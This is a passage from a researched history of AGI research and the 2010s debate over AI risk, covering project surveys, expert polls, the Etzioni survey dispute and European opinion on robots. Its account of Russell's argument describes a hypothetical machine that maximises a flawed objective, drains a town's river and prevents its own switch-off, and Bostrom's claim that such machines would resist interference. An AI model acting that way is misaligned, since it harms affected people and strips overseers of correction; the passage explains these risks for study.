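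It was awkward to say in public that you were working on AGI. A profile of Hassabis republished by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, describes how he began a talk in San Francisco in August 2010 by saying he would discuss approaches to building AGI, and paused before the word "AGI". The writer took the pause as a sign of how bold the ambition was, but Hassabis may just have been nervous. Legg told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on the "lunatic fringe", and that people at conferences were still rolling their eyes when DeepMind started. Altman said in a 2023 interview that people had thought OpenAI's founders were insane to announce that they would work on AGI. Legg and Altman were both looking back after their companies had succeeded, and founders tend to like recalling that nobody believed in them. But their memories fit what Goertzel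 and Ng said about the same years.

DeepMind had close personal and intellectual links to the AGI movement. Hutter had supervised Legg's doctorate and later took leave from his university to work at DeepMind. Like AIXI, a reinforcement learning agent gets only observations and rewards and has to work out everything else. DeepMind's Atari system of 2015 received pixels and a score, and used a deep network to do approximately, for simple games, what AIXI was supposed to do perfectly for any world.

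The programmes differed most in their daily work. An OpenCog developer started with a design for a mind and spent years implementing it. DeepMind's researchers trained networks on games, measured the scores and published in the same journals and conferences as the rest of the field. Someone who thought DeepMind's long-term aim was absurd could still admire AlphaGo. DeepMind's approach, which later went furthest, also let it hire researchers who had no interest in AGI.

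Wang left AlphaGo off his list of representative AGI projects because he did not consider it clearly oriented towards AGI. He noted that several large companies had called their results steps towards AGI when their methods only extended deep learning or combined existing techniques. According to the Future of Life Institute's slides, Hassabis put the chance of AGI within fifteen years, or by about 2029, at 50 percent. If the slides are accurate, he was more optimistic than most AGI researchers.

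### How many projects there were

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to count every active AGI project. Baum searched conference papers, websites and news articles and found 45 projects, with people or partners in 30 countries. He included deep learning groups only if they said they were trying to build AGI, because they would otherwise have made up most of the count. He counted brain emulation as a form of AGI.

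Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, later sorted the same 45 projects by a clearer standard of size:

| Size | Full-time staff (approximate) | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 or fewer | 13 |
| Small to medium | 5 to 15 | 12 |
| Medium | 15 to 30 | 14 |
| Medium to large | 30 to 50 | 2 |
| Large | 50 or more | 4 |

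AGI projects ranged in size from one person's hobby to more than 100 full-time staff. The four large ones were DeepMind, OpenAI, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain. None of these four grew out of the cognitive architectures or reasoning systems that filled the AGI conferences.

If each of the other 41 projects was in the middle of its size range, they had about 550 people between them. This figure is very rough, because the size labels also reflected funding, publications and part-time helpers. By comparison, the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers went to 1,634 people, and it covered only those with papers at either of two conferences in a single year.

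Universities hosted 20 of the 45 projects at least in part, companies 17, non-profits five and governments four, and two had no institution. (Three projects fall into two groups.) Ten had some link to the military, mostly through grants for basic research. Baum's employer, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, stressed that 45 was a minimum. Fitzgerald and colleagues, who also searched company databases and code-sharing sites, found another 25 projects that had been active in 2017. All but one of these had fewer than about 15 staff, and most were private companies, so the typical AGI project was even smaller than Baum's first count suggested and less likely to be at a university.

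The count also shows that few technology companies were openly working on AGI. The team examined seven large companies, including Amazon, Apple and Intel, and found no AGI project at any of them. It classed the work of Google Brain, Google's other main AI group, as mostly narrow AI.

### What the two sides disagreed about

The 2012–13 poll allows a direct comparison, because participants in AGI meetings and the most-cited authors in AI answered the same questions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has its looser meaning here, a machine that matches a typical person in most professions. Müller and Bostrom published the results for each group:

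| | AGI participants | Most-cited authors |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 72 | 29 |
| Median year for a 10 percent chance of HLMI | 2022 | 2024 |
| Median year for a 50 percent chance | 2040 | 2050 |
| Median year for a 90 percent chance | 2065 | 2070 |
| Average year for a 50 percent chance | 2073 | 2072 |
| Median chance of superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | 15 percent | 5 percent |
| Median chance within 30 years of HLMI | 90 percent | 50 percent |
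| Chose whole brain emulation as a promising approach | 46 percent | 0 percent |

The groups gave surprisingly similar dates. Their median dates for an even chance were ten years apart, a small gap given that the answers within each group had a standard deviation of more than a century. Their mean dates were almost identical because a few AGI participants also gave very distant dates.

The poll may understate the gap, however, because sceptics among the most-cited authors had little reason to reply. In Stuart Armstrong's collection of published predictions, the share that put human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead was twice as high among AGI researchers as among other AI researchers. The 2018 Prague respondents also gave earlier dates than the rest. AGI researchers probably expected human-level machines sooner, but many mainstream researchers expected them within the same few decades.

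The groups differed much more about what would happen next, with AGI participants far more confident that superintelligence would follow within thirty years. This fits AGI researchers' view that intelligence comes from one good design, since a better design should then improve everything the machine does. If intelligence is instead a large collection of separate skills, each may need its own slow improvement.

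Some AGI researchers also planned for their systems to improve themselves. Kristinn Thórisson's AERA, in Reykjavik, was supposed to grow from a small "seed" of code by building and revising its own models of the world. Bas Steunebrink and Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change would help. People who work on such systems will naturally take an intelligence explosion more seriously, but people who already do may also be more likely to choose such work. The poll cannot separate the two effects.

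Whole brain emulation was the only method on which the groups differed significantly. None of the 29 most-cited authors chose it, while nearly half of the AGI participants did. Respondents could choose as many methods as they liked, and 42 percent of the whole sample chose integrated cognitive architectures, slightly more than chose neural networks. Support for architectures did not differ significantly between groups, so the most-cited authors were not rejecting the kind of system that Goertzel and Laird were building, at least as something that might contribute one day. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the methods people favoured and the dates they gave.

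The field's main division was over whether to work on general intelligence now, which the poll did not cover. Wang and Goertzel wrote that AGI researchers were more or less united in treating AI as one problem, while the mainstream saw a group of loosely related ones. They added that AGI researchers believed they could attack this problem directly instead of leaving it to some unspecified future time. These researchers thought a whole mind raised problems of its own, such as how to coordinate perception, memory and planning, which nobody would solve by studying the parts separately.

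Most researchers saw more immediate reasons to study individual parts of intelligence. Tom Dietterich, a well-known machine learning researcher, commented on the poll that he saw no incentive for anyone to build machines with broad powers to act. He could imagine systems that drew on all the world's information to advise people but had very limited permission to act themselves. An anonymous respondent wrote that researchers should first find "some hints about being on the right direction".

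### Why the field kept its distance

Memories of broken promises were part of the reason. One anonymous respondent to the poll noted that past expectations of AI had been very ambitious. AGI researchers replied that the old failures showed the problem was hard, which they had never denied, but that this was no reason to stop. Wang avoided repeating the old mistake and called any claim that AGI would arrive in a particular year a personal opinion. Others were less careful, including Yamakawa, whose forecast of 2017 to 2025 was the kind of prediction that made colleagues wary.

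Careers and money mattered too, though the evidence is indirect. Twelve of Baum's 45 projects were inactive by 2020, and several academic ones had ended when their leader retired or changed jobs. A student who joined such a project risked spending years on a system that few others used. The leading textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, praised the field because it was now more common to "build on existing theories than to propose brand new ones" and because researchers supported their claims with theorems or hard experimental evidence. An AGI project usually proposed a brand new theory and might take a decade to produce an experiment. Wang and Goertzel quoted the passage and replied that this rigour had greatly slowed conceptual progress.

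One respondent to the poll called for "major funding" for AGI, but AGI researchers did not seem to think money was the main obstacle. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, organisers asked 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference, most of them active AI researchers, to imagine that the field received $100 billion (or $1 billion on some forms, because of a typing error), and their forecasts changed by only a few years.

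The lack of agreed tests was a more serious problem. Anyone could see how far error rates on ImageNet had fallen. Nobody could say whether OpenCog was more intelligent in 2016 than in 2012, or whether it was more intelligent than NARS. The movement had plenty of proposals. Selmer Bringsjord and John Licato suggested giving machines the intelligence tests that psychologists give people. Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as the reward it could earn across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

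intelligence of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The definition is precise, but nobody can calculate its value, for much the same reasons that nobody can run AIXI.

Wang answered that different projects were trying to reproduce different things, such as the brain's structure, human behaviour or the general principles of rational thought, so no single test could be fair to all of them. AGI researchers could also point out that whenever the field picked a test, someone built a special-purpose machine to pass it, as had happened with chess, *Jeopardy!* and Go. This was a good objection to any one test, but it left a funding agency or a doctoral student with no way of telling which project to back.

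Finally, many people doubted that the work was any good. JASON thought AGI research had far more visibility than its size or success justified. Some of the harshest comments came from people who knew the movement well. Robert Wenzel, who had built a system of his own and attended the 2012 AGI conference in Oxford, wrote that he had seen no significant progress since the 1990s. He thought an outsider might create AGI more or less by accident. An anonymous respondent saw no persuasive argument against AGI, but had met nobody who could argue persuasively that their own plan was the right one.

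Wang and Goertzel conceded much of this, writing that AGI researchers had not agreed on a goal or a method and that no single theory of AGI was widely accepted. They could fairly add that mainstream AI had made no clear progress towards general intelligence either, but that did not show that designing whole minds was the better approach. To show that, they needed a system that could do something narrow AI could not, and in 2016 they did not have one that convinced outsiders.

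The term "AGI" caught on more widely than the designs for building it. By 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues had found 39 further projects, most of them small companies, that claimed to be working on AGI or something similar but showed little or no sign of doing so. The researchers suspected some were using such terms to attract attention.

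## Did researchers think advanced AI would be dangerous?

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up a panel on the long-term effects of AI. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, among them Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Tom Dietterich. After several months of emails and phone calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

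The chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), liked the symbolism, but in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* they stressed how different the two situations were. The biologists of 1975 had just learned to modify genes and had recently paused their experiments, while AI researchers in 2009 openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of human control over machines, and it wanted researchers to tell the public how unlikely these outcomes were. It complained that the public, futurists and science fiction writers dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked nearer problems, such as criminal software that might learn about its victims over a long period before acting.

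The panel still saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Some members also wanted to define "intelligence explosion" better, so that researchers could study how likely one was. Not all members shared the general scepticism. David McAllester, who chaired the group on long-term control, thought machines would inevitably design better versions of themselves one day, and elsewhere called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

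About five years later, Selman reported in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a talk, that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their view. At the time of the panel, most warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed alarmist. Since then, machines had begun to see and hear. For decades, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that something else would supply facts about the machine's surroundings, which was now possible. Selman gave no figures, so this is one well-placed person's impression.

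Selman also said there was no consensus about what to do. The DNA experiments had posed immediate risks to the people doing them, and biologists could physically contain the experiments. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but the face recognition such a drone would need already existed. He thought it more promising to build in safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a second AI system that monitored the first.

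The panel also led to Stanford's AI100 study. Its founding memo, *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), lists loss of control as one of 18 possible topics. Horvitz wrote that research could reduce people's anxieties by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely.

### How the question reached the public

In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote a newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They used the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine, to argue that the subject was more than science fiction. Creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, they said, and might be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. They wrote that if aliens sent a message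 saying they would arrive in a few decades, nobody would just promise to leave the lights on, yet only a few non-profit institutes were doing serious research on the risks of AI.

That summer Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who had co-written the 2012–13 poll, published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, that most goals would give it reasons to gain resources and resist interference, and that people therefore needed to work out how to control one before anyone built it. Bostrom did not claim that such a machine would come soon, and wrote that his argument did not require people to be "on the threshold of a big breakthrough". He thought the experts in his own poll had given too little probability to late dates.

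The entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August. According to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*, he suggested that AI could be "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in October he compared developing it to summoning a demon. He also called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" there, which became his best-known remark on the subject. News reports usually left out how tentative the remark was, but Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quotes him as saying "If I were to guess" and then "it's probably that" in answer to an audience question.

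In December, the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quoted Hawking as saying that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about his new speech system, which contained some simple AI. He expected full AI to redesign itself ever faster, and thought people could not compete because they evolve slowly. The same article quoted Rollo Carpenter, who made the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter thought people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time", but said nobody could know whether a machine smarter than people would help them, ignore them or destroy them.

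An open letter followed in January 2015, just after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit Tegmark had helped found, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, reported that more than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, and thousands of people signed later. Musk gave $10 million for research grants four days after that notice, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

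The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls for research to make sure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". It mentions nothing worse than "potential pitfalls", though a longer document attached to it discussed how to keep control of very capable systems. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did all three founders of DeepMind and several members of the 2009 panel. Etzioni also signed, and within two years he was the field's best-known critic of Bostrom's book. A signature therefore shows that a researcher supported work on making AI reliable and beneficial, but it is poor evidence that they feared extinction.

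Some researchers went further. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, told the institute's conference that there was a significant chance of human-level AI within the audience's lifetimes. He said such machines "will not be under our control" and that society needed to prepare for them.

### Russell's argument

Russell, co-author of the field's leading textbook, made a version of the argument that does not depend on machines becoming conscious or hostile. He published it in late 2014 in an online debate started by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whose *The Myth Of AI* compared belief in AI to a religion.

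Russell began with AI researchers' existing goal of building machines that make good decisions. In *AI*, a set of slides for a talk, he said that machines would eventually make better decisions than people because they would take more information into account and look further ahead. "Better" here means better at achieving the objective a designer has given the machine. Russell saw two problems with this.

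The objective may leave out things that people value, since nobody can write a complete list of them. A machine that maximises an incomplete objective will often push whatever is missing from it to an extreme. Suppose a town lets a machine divide 100 units of river water. It sends x units to a factory and leaves 100 − x in the river. The designers have told it to maximise the factory's output, which rises with x. The townspeople care about the river as well, and the value of the result to them is

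V = √x + √(100 − x).

| Water for the factory | Water left in the river | Value to the town |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

If the factory starts with 10 units, a weak machine that raises this to 50 makes the town better off. A stronger machine with the same objective raises it to 100, which dries up the river and leaves the town worse off than at the start. The objective was flawed from the beginning, but the flaw did no harm until the machine became more capable.

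This happens because the factory and the river compete for the same water. If the river had a separate supply, the machine would have no reason to touch it, so Russell was right to write "often" and not "always". But a more capable machine could find uses for more things, so its objective would conflict with more of what people care about. Russell compared the result to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

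The second problem is that the machine has reasons to keep itself running. The townspeople could switch it off when they saw the river falling. A machine able to predict this would also predict that the factory would then get less water, so preventing the switch-off would help it reach its objective. Gaining money or computing power could help in the same way. None of this requires the machine to fear death or enjoy power. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell later argued that simply switching such a machine off was no more of a plan than hoping to beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares.

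Russell wanted the field to change its goal from building intelligence as such to building intelligence that was provably aligned with human values. He did not conclude that research should stop. He thought engineers would need to solve part of the alignment problem anyway, even for fairly simple machines that worked around people.

The argument shows how a disaster could happen, but not how likely one is. Luke Muehlhauser, then director of MIRI, defended Russell's reasoning in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, but admitted that it did not establish a serious threat on its own. The technical problems might look easier after a few more decades of research, and governments might cooperate in time, as they did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

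The danger depends largely on how quickly machines improve. If the machine in the example moved from 50 units to 60, then 70, the townspeople would see the river shrinking and could correct the objective. If it jumped straight from 50 to 100, they would have no warning. Researchers were divided about whether gradual or sudden improvement was more likely. In the 2016 survey, respondents estimated the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, after human-level machines existed. According to AI Impacts, the median answer was 20 percent within two years of that point and 80 percent within thirty.

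### The case against worrying

The most quoted dismissal came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He said in 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, said that questions about machines overtaking people were "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". Rodney Brooks thought the relevant timescale was centuries.

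Ng's comparison depends on general AI being as remote as overpopulation on Mars, and the comparison with aliens depends on AI being on its way, but neither comparison is evidence for its assumption. Muehlhauser said that he and Bostrom both expected human-level machines later than most AI scientists did, but wanted to start work on safety at once because they thought it would take several decades. The sceptics therefore needed to show that general AI would take longer to arrive than the work of preparing for it, and nobody had a reliable estimate of either.

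Russell answered claims that advanced AI was far off with an example from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Within 24 hours Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not that experts usually are. AI researchers had often made the opposite mistake of expecting too much too soon, as Herbert Simon did in his prediction about chess.

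Other critics said that intelligence does not bring a desire for power. Steven Pinker, a psychologist who joined the debate over Lanier's essay, thought that people who feared AI were projecting the mentality of dominant males onto machines. LeCun similarly argued that evolution had given people such drives and that engineers had no need to build them into machines. This is a good reply to films about robot uprisings, but not to Russell's argument, in which a machine protects itself only to finish its task. A stronger reply would be that engineers need not build machines that pursue one objective without limit. The AI100 panel came close to this when it noted that no machine yet had long-term goals of its own.

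Critics also worried about how the alarm would affect the field and public attention. LeCun had warned in 2013 that hype "killed AI four times in the last five decades". Horvitz asked in his memo whether premature fear might slow or stop valuable research. He pointed out that hospitals were already slow to adopt useful AI systems and that people died as a result, and he expected such missed opportunities to keep outweighing the dangers some people saw. Lanier's complaint was more political. He compared talk of serving AI to telling people they were building pyramids for a god when the work benefited an elite.

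Etzioni similarly wrote that gloomy predictions often ignored the medical errors and car accidents that AI could prevent. Russell thought this was like telling engineers not to study meltdowns because nuclear power might be cheap. He was right that a benefit does not cancel a risk, but his reply does not address the critics' other argument, that long-term fears drew limited attention and effort away from nearer problems. Neither side offered data on whether this was happening.

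The two sides were closer than their rhetoric suggests. LeCun also said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, people needed to "think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". Horvitz told an American radio interviewer that he had mixed feelings, and that even a small chance of such scenarios justified some work on them now. Russell said that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research.

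### The dispute of 2016

In September 2016 Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He based it on a new survey. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI had sent one anonymous question on his behalf that March to 193 of its Fellows, who are chosen for long records of important work in AI. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty Fellows replied.

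| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 percent | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5 percent | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5 percent | 54 |
| Never | 25 percent | 20 |

Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Since 92.5 percent of the Fellows had chosen that answer or "never", he concluded that few of the people who should know saw AI as a threat.

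The political scientist Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked the Fellows about a threat. A person can expect superintelligence in forty years and still find it dangerous, just as a person can worry about the climate of 2060. Russell was one of the 54 Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and was surprised to find his answer used as evidence that he was not worried. He and Dafoe added that the headline could as easily have been that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable. That would also have been an exaggeration, since experts who expect superintelligence don't necessarily think it is inevitable.

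Their main objection was correct, but the evidence they offered in place of Etzioni's was weak. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machines would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Only 29 of the 100 had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. In that case, because the views of the 71 who did not reply were unknown, the share among all 100 could have been anywhere from 15 to 86 percent. Etzioni had more replies and a higher response rate (41 percent), but the question he asked did not support his conclusion.

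The 15 percent figure also combined two answers, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", so a researcher who expected mass unemployment but no danger to human survival could have contributed to it. The most-cited authors gave the first answer an average probability of 13 percent and the second 8 percent.

Dafoe and Russell called the two surveys "entirely consistent". The dates are consistent, because more than half of Bostrom's respondents also put even odds of merely human-level machines more than 25 years away. But a quarter of Etzioni's Fellows answered "never", compared with about 4 percent in the earlier poll. This may be because the Fellows were considering superintelligence, which is a harder target, or because they were a more sceptical group.

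Etzioni replied that November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He defended his survey as unique data, but did not explain how a question about dates could show whether respondents were afraid.

### What researchers answered when asked about harm

Donald Michie's 1972 poll asked researchers about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. According to Müller and Bostrom, about half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents thought human-level machines were at least twenty years away, but many of them still saw a risk.

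Respondents to the 2012–13 poll assumed that machines could carry out most professions as well as a typical person, then divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The table gives the average answers.

| Effect on humanity | Philosophy conference | AGI meetings | Greek AI association | Most-cited authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 17% | 28% | 31% | 20% |
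| On balance good | 24% | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| More or less neutral | 23% | 12% | 20% | 19% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 12% | 13% | 13% |
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 18% | 24% | 6% | 8% |

Müller and Bostrom reported in their summary that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad result. That figure depends heavily on who replied. AGI participants put the chance at 36 percent and people from the philosophy conference put it at 35 percent, but the most-cited authors put it at only 21 percent and the Greek researchers at 19 percent. The first two groups supplied 115 of the 170 replies.

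Participants in the AGI meetings gave the highest chance of catastrophe, although most of them did technical work and shared the goal of building such machines. They also thought an extremely good result more likely than the most-cited authors did, and gave the lowest probability to a neutral one. This fits their confidence that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI, since a bigger change makes a neutral outcome less likely. Their estimate of catastrophe may also have been higher because one of the two meetings was specifically about the impacts and risks of general AI, and would have attracted people who already took the risks seriously.

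The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers is better evidence of mainstream opinion. Grace and colleagues asked nearly the same question, but about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probabilities were 20 percent for an extremely good result, 25 percent for a good one, 20 percent for a neutral one, 10 percent for a bad one and 5 percent for an extremely bad one, with human extinction given as an example. Medians need not add up to 100. The typical researcher expected more good than harm, but at least half of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad result at 5 percent or more.

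This 5 percent is a median, so it is not comparable with the 8 or 24 percent in the table, which are averages. If five people put the chance of disaster at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 50 percent, the median is 5 percent but the average is about 13 percent. Respondents also assumed that the machines would exist at some point, and the question covered all the time after that, so the answer was not a forecast for this century. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, thought it notable that scientists would give their own project a 5 percent chance of something close to extinction, but she added that people may be bad at using small probabilities. A respondent who thought the chance was tiny but not zero could easily have written 5 percent.

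Other questions in the survey did not depend on small numbers. Some respondents read an extract from Russell's argument and said whether it pointed to an important problem:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% |
| Not an important problem | 19% |
| A moderately important problem | 31% |
| A very important problem | 34% |
| Among the most important problems in the field | 5% |

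Seventy percent of respondents thought the problem was at least moderately important. But 63 percent said working on it today was less or much less valuable than working on other problems in AI, while 28 percent said it was equally valuable and about 8 percent said it was more valuable.

A third of respondents thought the problem was harder than others in the field, 42 percent thought it equally hard, and about a quarter thought it easier, so a belief that it was easy does not explain their answer. Respondents were not asked for their reasons, but the most likely explanation is timing. Most expected the machines in question to be decades away, and many probably thought that later researchers would know more about what needed fixing.

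AI Impacts summed up these answers as broad support for both "the premises and conclusions" of the arguments for AI safety. The answers do show broad support for the premises. But Russell and Bostrom wanted people to conclude that researchers should start work well in advance, and most respondents ranked that work below the field's other problems.

There was more support for AI safety research in general. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give it a higher priority, and 12 percent wanted a lower one. But the questionnaire defined safety research as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks. Its examples included making algorithms easier to interpret and studying government policy, as well as long-term dangers to human survival. Someone worried only about unreliable medical software could have asked for more of it. Respondents were also giving their views on society's priorities, and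 it is easier to support a change in those than in one's own research.

The survey also asked how much public concern about AI came from misunderstandings. Of the 74 people who described the most important misunderstanding, 13 said the public underestimated how far away general AI was at the current rate of progress. Eleven mentioned the idea that AI would control people or be in conflict with them, and seven blamed fiction. Only two thought the public overestimated the distance to human-level AI, and two thought it underestimated risks to society as a whole.

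These results can test JASON's claim, in a January 2017 report, that the supposed existential threats from AI seemed "at best uninformed" to "most computer scientists". JASON cited no poll, and its reason was that the warnings concerned AGI, a small research area, and had little to do with the fastest-advancing parts of AI. The report quoted Hawking and Musk as examples of the warnings, and described the 2015 open letter as cautioning against "dire consequences", which is stronger than anything in the letter.

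Machine learning researchers are only one group of computer scientists, so JASON may have been right about how most of the profession reacted to Hawking and Musk. Hawking's warning relied on a machine redesigning itself faster and faster, and half of the researchers asked in 2016 thought the argument for such an explosion was probably wrong. Russell's argument does not depend on an explosion, and only 11 percent of those who read it said the problem was not real.

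## What did the public think of AI, and what picture did the press give it?

Stanford's AI100 panel and JASON both thought films had given ordinary people exaggerated fears of AI. Polls from the 2010s show how much people knew about AI and how worried they were, but it is much harder to find out where their worries came from.

### Europeans and robots, 2012 to 2017

The best series of polls comes from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey programme, which asked about robots in 2012, 2014 and 2017. For the first, *Public Attitudes towards Robots* (2012), TNS Opinion & Social interviewed 26,751 people aged 15 and over in their homes in 27 countries. The Commission had a stake in the results because, according to the report's introduction, robotics was a key technology for European competitiveness and officials needed to understand public opinion in order to "improve the image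 of robots".

Interviewers first described a robot as a machine that helps people with everyday tasks without constant guidance. Their examples, according to Gnambs and Appel's *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, were a co-worker on a factory floor, a robot cleaner, and a machine for dangerous work such as search and rescue. The interviewers then asked whether people generally had a very positive, fairly positive, fairly negative or very negative view of robots. People who have just heard about three useful jobs for robots are probably more likely to answer favourably.

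In 2012, 70 percent of people in the EU had a positive view of robots, according to the European Commission (2012). Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015) gives the results of the next survey, in which 27,801 people were interviewed in person in late 2014. The last survey was in March 2017.

| Share of Europeans who | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
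|---|---|---|---|
| Had a positive view of robots | 70% | 64% | about 60% |
| Called robots a good thing for society | 76% | 72% | 68% |
| Thought robots needed careful management | 91% | 89% | 88% |

Innovators Magazine reported the 68 percent figure. The other 2017 figures come from the Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's report on American opinion. In 2017, 67 percent of men and 54 percent of women had a positive view, or about 60 percent overall.

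The 2017 result is harder to compare with earlier ones because the question changed to ask about "robots and artificial intelligence" together, and some people may have disliked AI more than robots. Zhang and Dafoe tested this in America in 2018 by randomly assigning people to be asked whether AI, robots, or both required careful management. The three groups gave almost the same answers, but nearly everyone agrees with that statement whatever it is about, so it is a poor way to detect a difference. The fall from 70 to 64 percent is easier to interpret because it came before the wording changed.

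The psychologists Timo Gnambs and Markus Appel combined the general question with two similar ones into a score from 0 to 9. The average fell from 6.20 in 2012 to 6.01 in 2014 and 5.79 in 2017, so Europeans still leaned towards a good opinion of robots. The total drop was about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from 2012 would have been keener on robots than a random person from 2017 about 56% of the time. That is a small shift, but Gnambs and Appel point out that experiments designed to change people's attitudes usually produce a change of about the same size.

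Europeans who had used a robot liked robots better than those who had not. In 2012, 88 percent of them had a positive view, compared with 68 percent of everyone else, and in 2014 the figures were 82 and 60 percent. This does not prove that familiarity improves opinion, because people who already like robots are more likely to buy one. Opinion also worsened in both groups between 2012 and 2014, even though the share of Europeans who had used a robot rose slightly, from one in eight to one in seven.

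Country accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in the scores. Danes and Swedes were among the most favourable and Greeks among the least. Swedish opinion then fell about twice as far as the European average did.

### What people knew

Few people knew much about the technology. In a 2017 study for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, the pollster Ipsos MORI found that only 9 percent of the British public had heard of "machine learning". Nearly half of Americans told another pollster that year that they were unfamiliar with AI. Fewer than half of Europeans remembered hearing, reading or seeing anything about it in the previous twelve months.

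For *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, Zhang told the Future of Life Institute. Each person saw one of four terms ("AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics"), with no definition, and picked which of ten products used it. All ten used AI or machine learning. Of those given "AI", most picked each of social robots (64 percent), virtual assistants (63 percent), driverless cars, smart speakers and autonomous drones. Most did not pick Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, or the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon.

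Only 68 percent of respondents given the word "robotics" ticked industrial robots, which shows that some were answering carelessly. Carelessness would lower every figure, though, so it does not explain why people recognised AI in machines that talk or move but missed it in a search engine.

*Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021), a review of polls from many countries, concluded that people tend to think of AI as human-like and futuristic. When a representative sample of Britons described AI in 2018, 42 percent mentioned computers doing something like human thinking and 25 percent mentioned robots. In a survey of eight countries that year, 24 percent of people described AI as futuristic, and many of those referred to science fiction. Zhang also suspected an "AI effect", in which people stop thinking of a technology as AI once it works and becomes ordinary. Many people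 who told pollsters they feared or welcomed AI were therefore probably not thinking of the AI they used every day.

### What people hoped and feared

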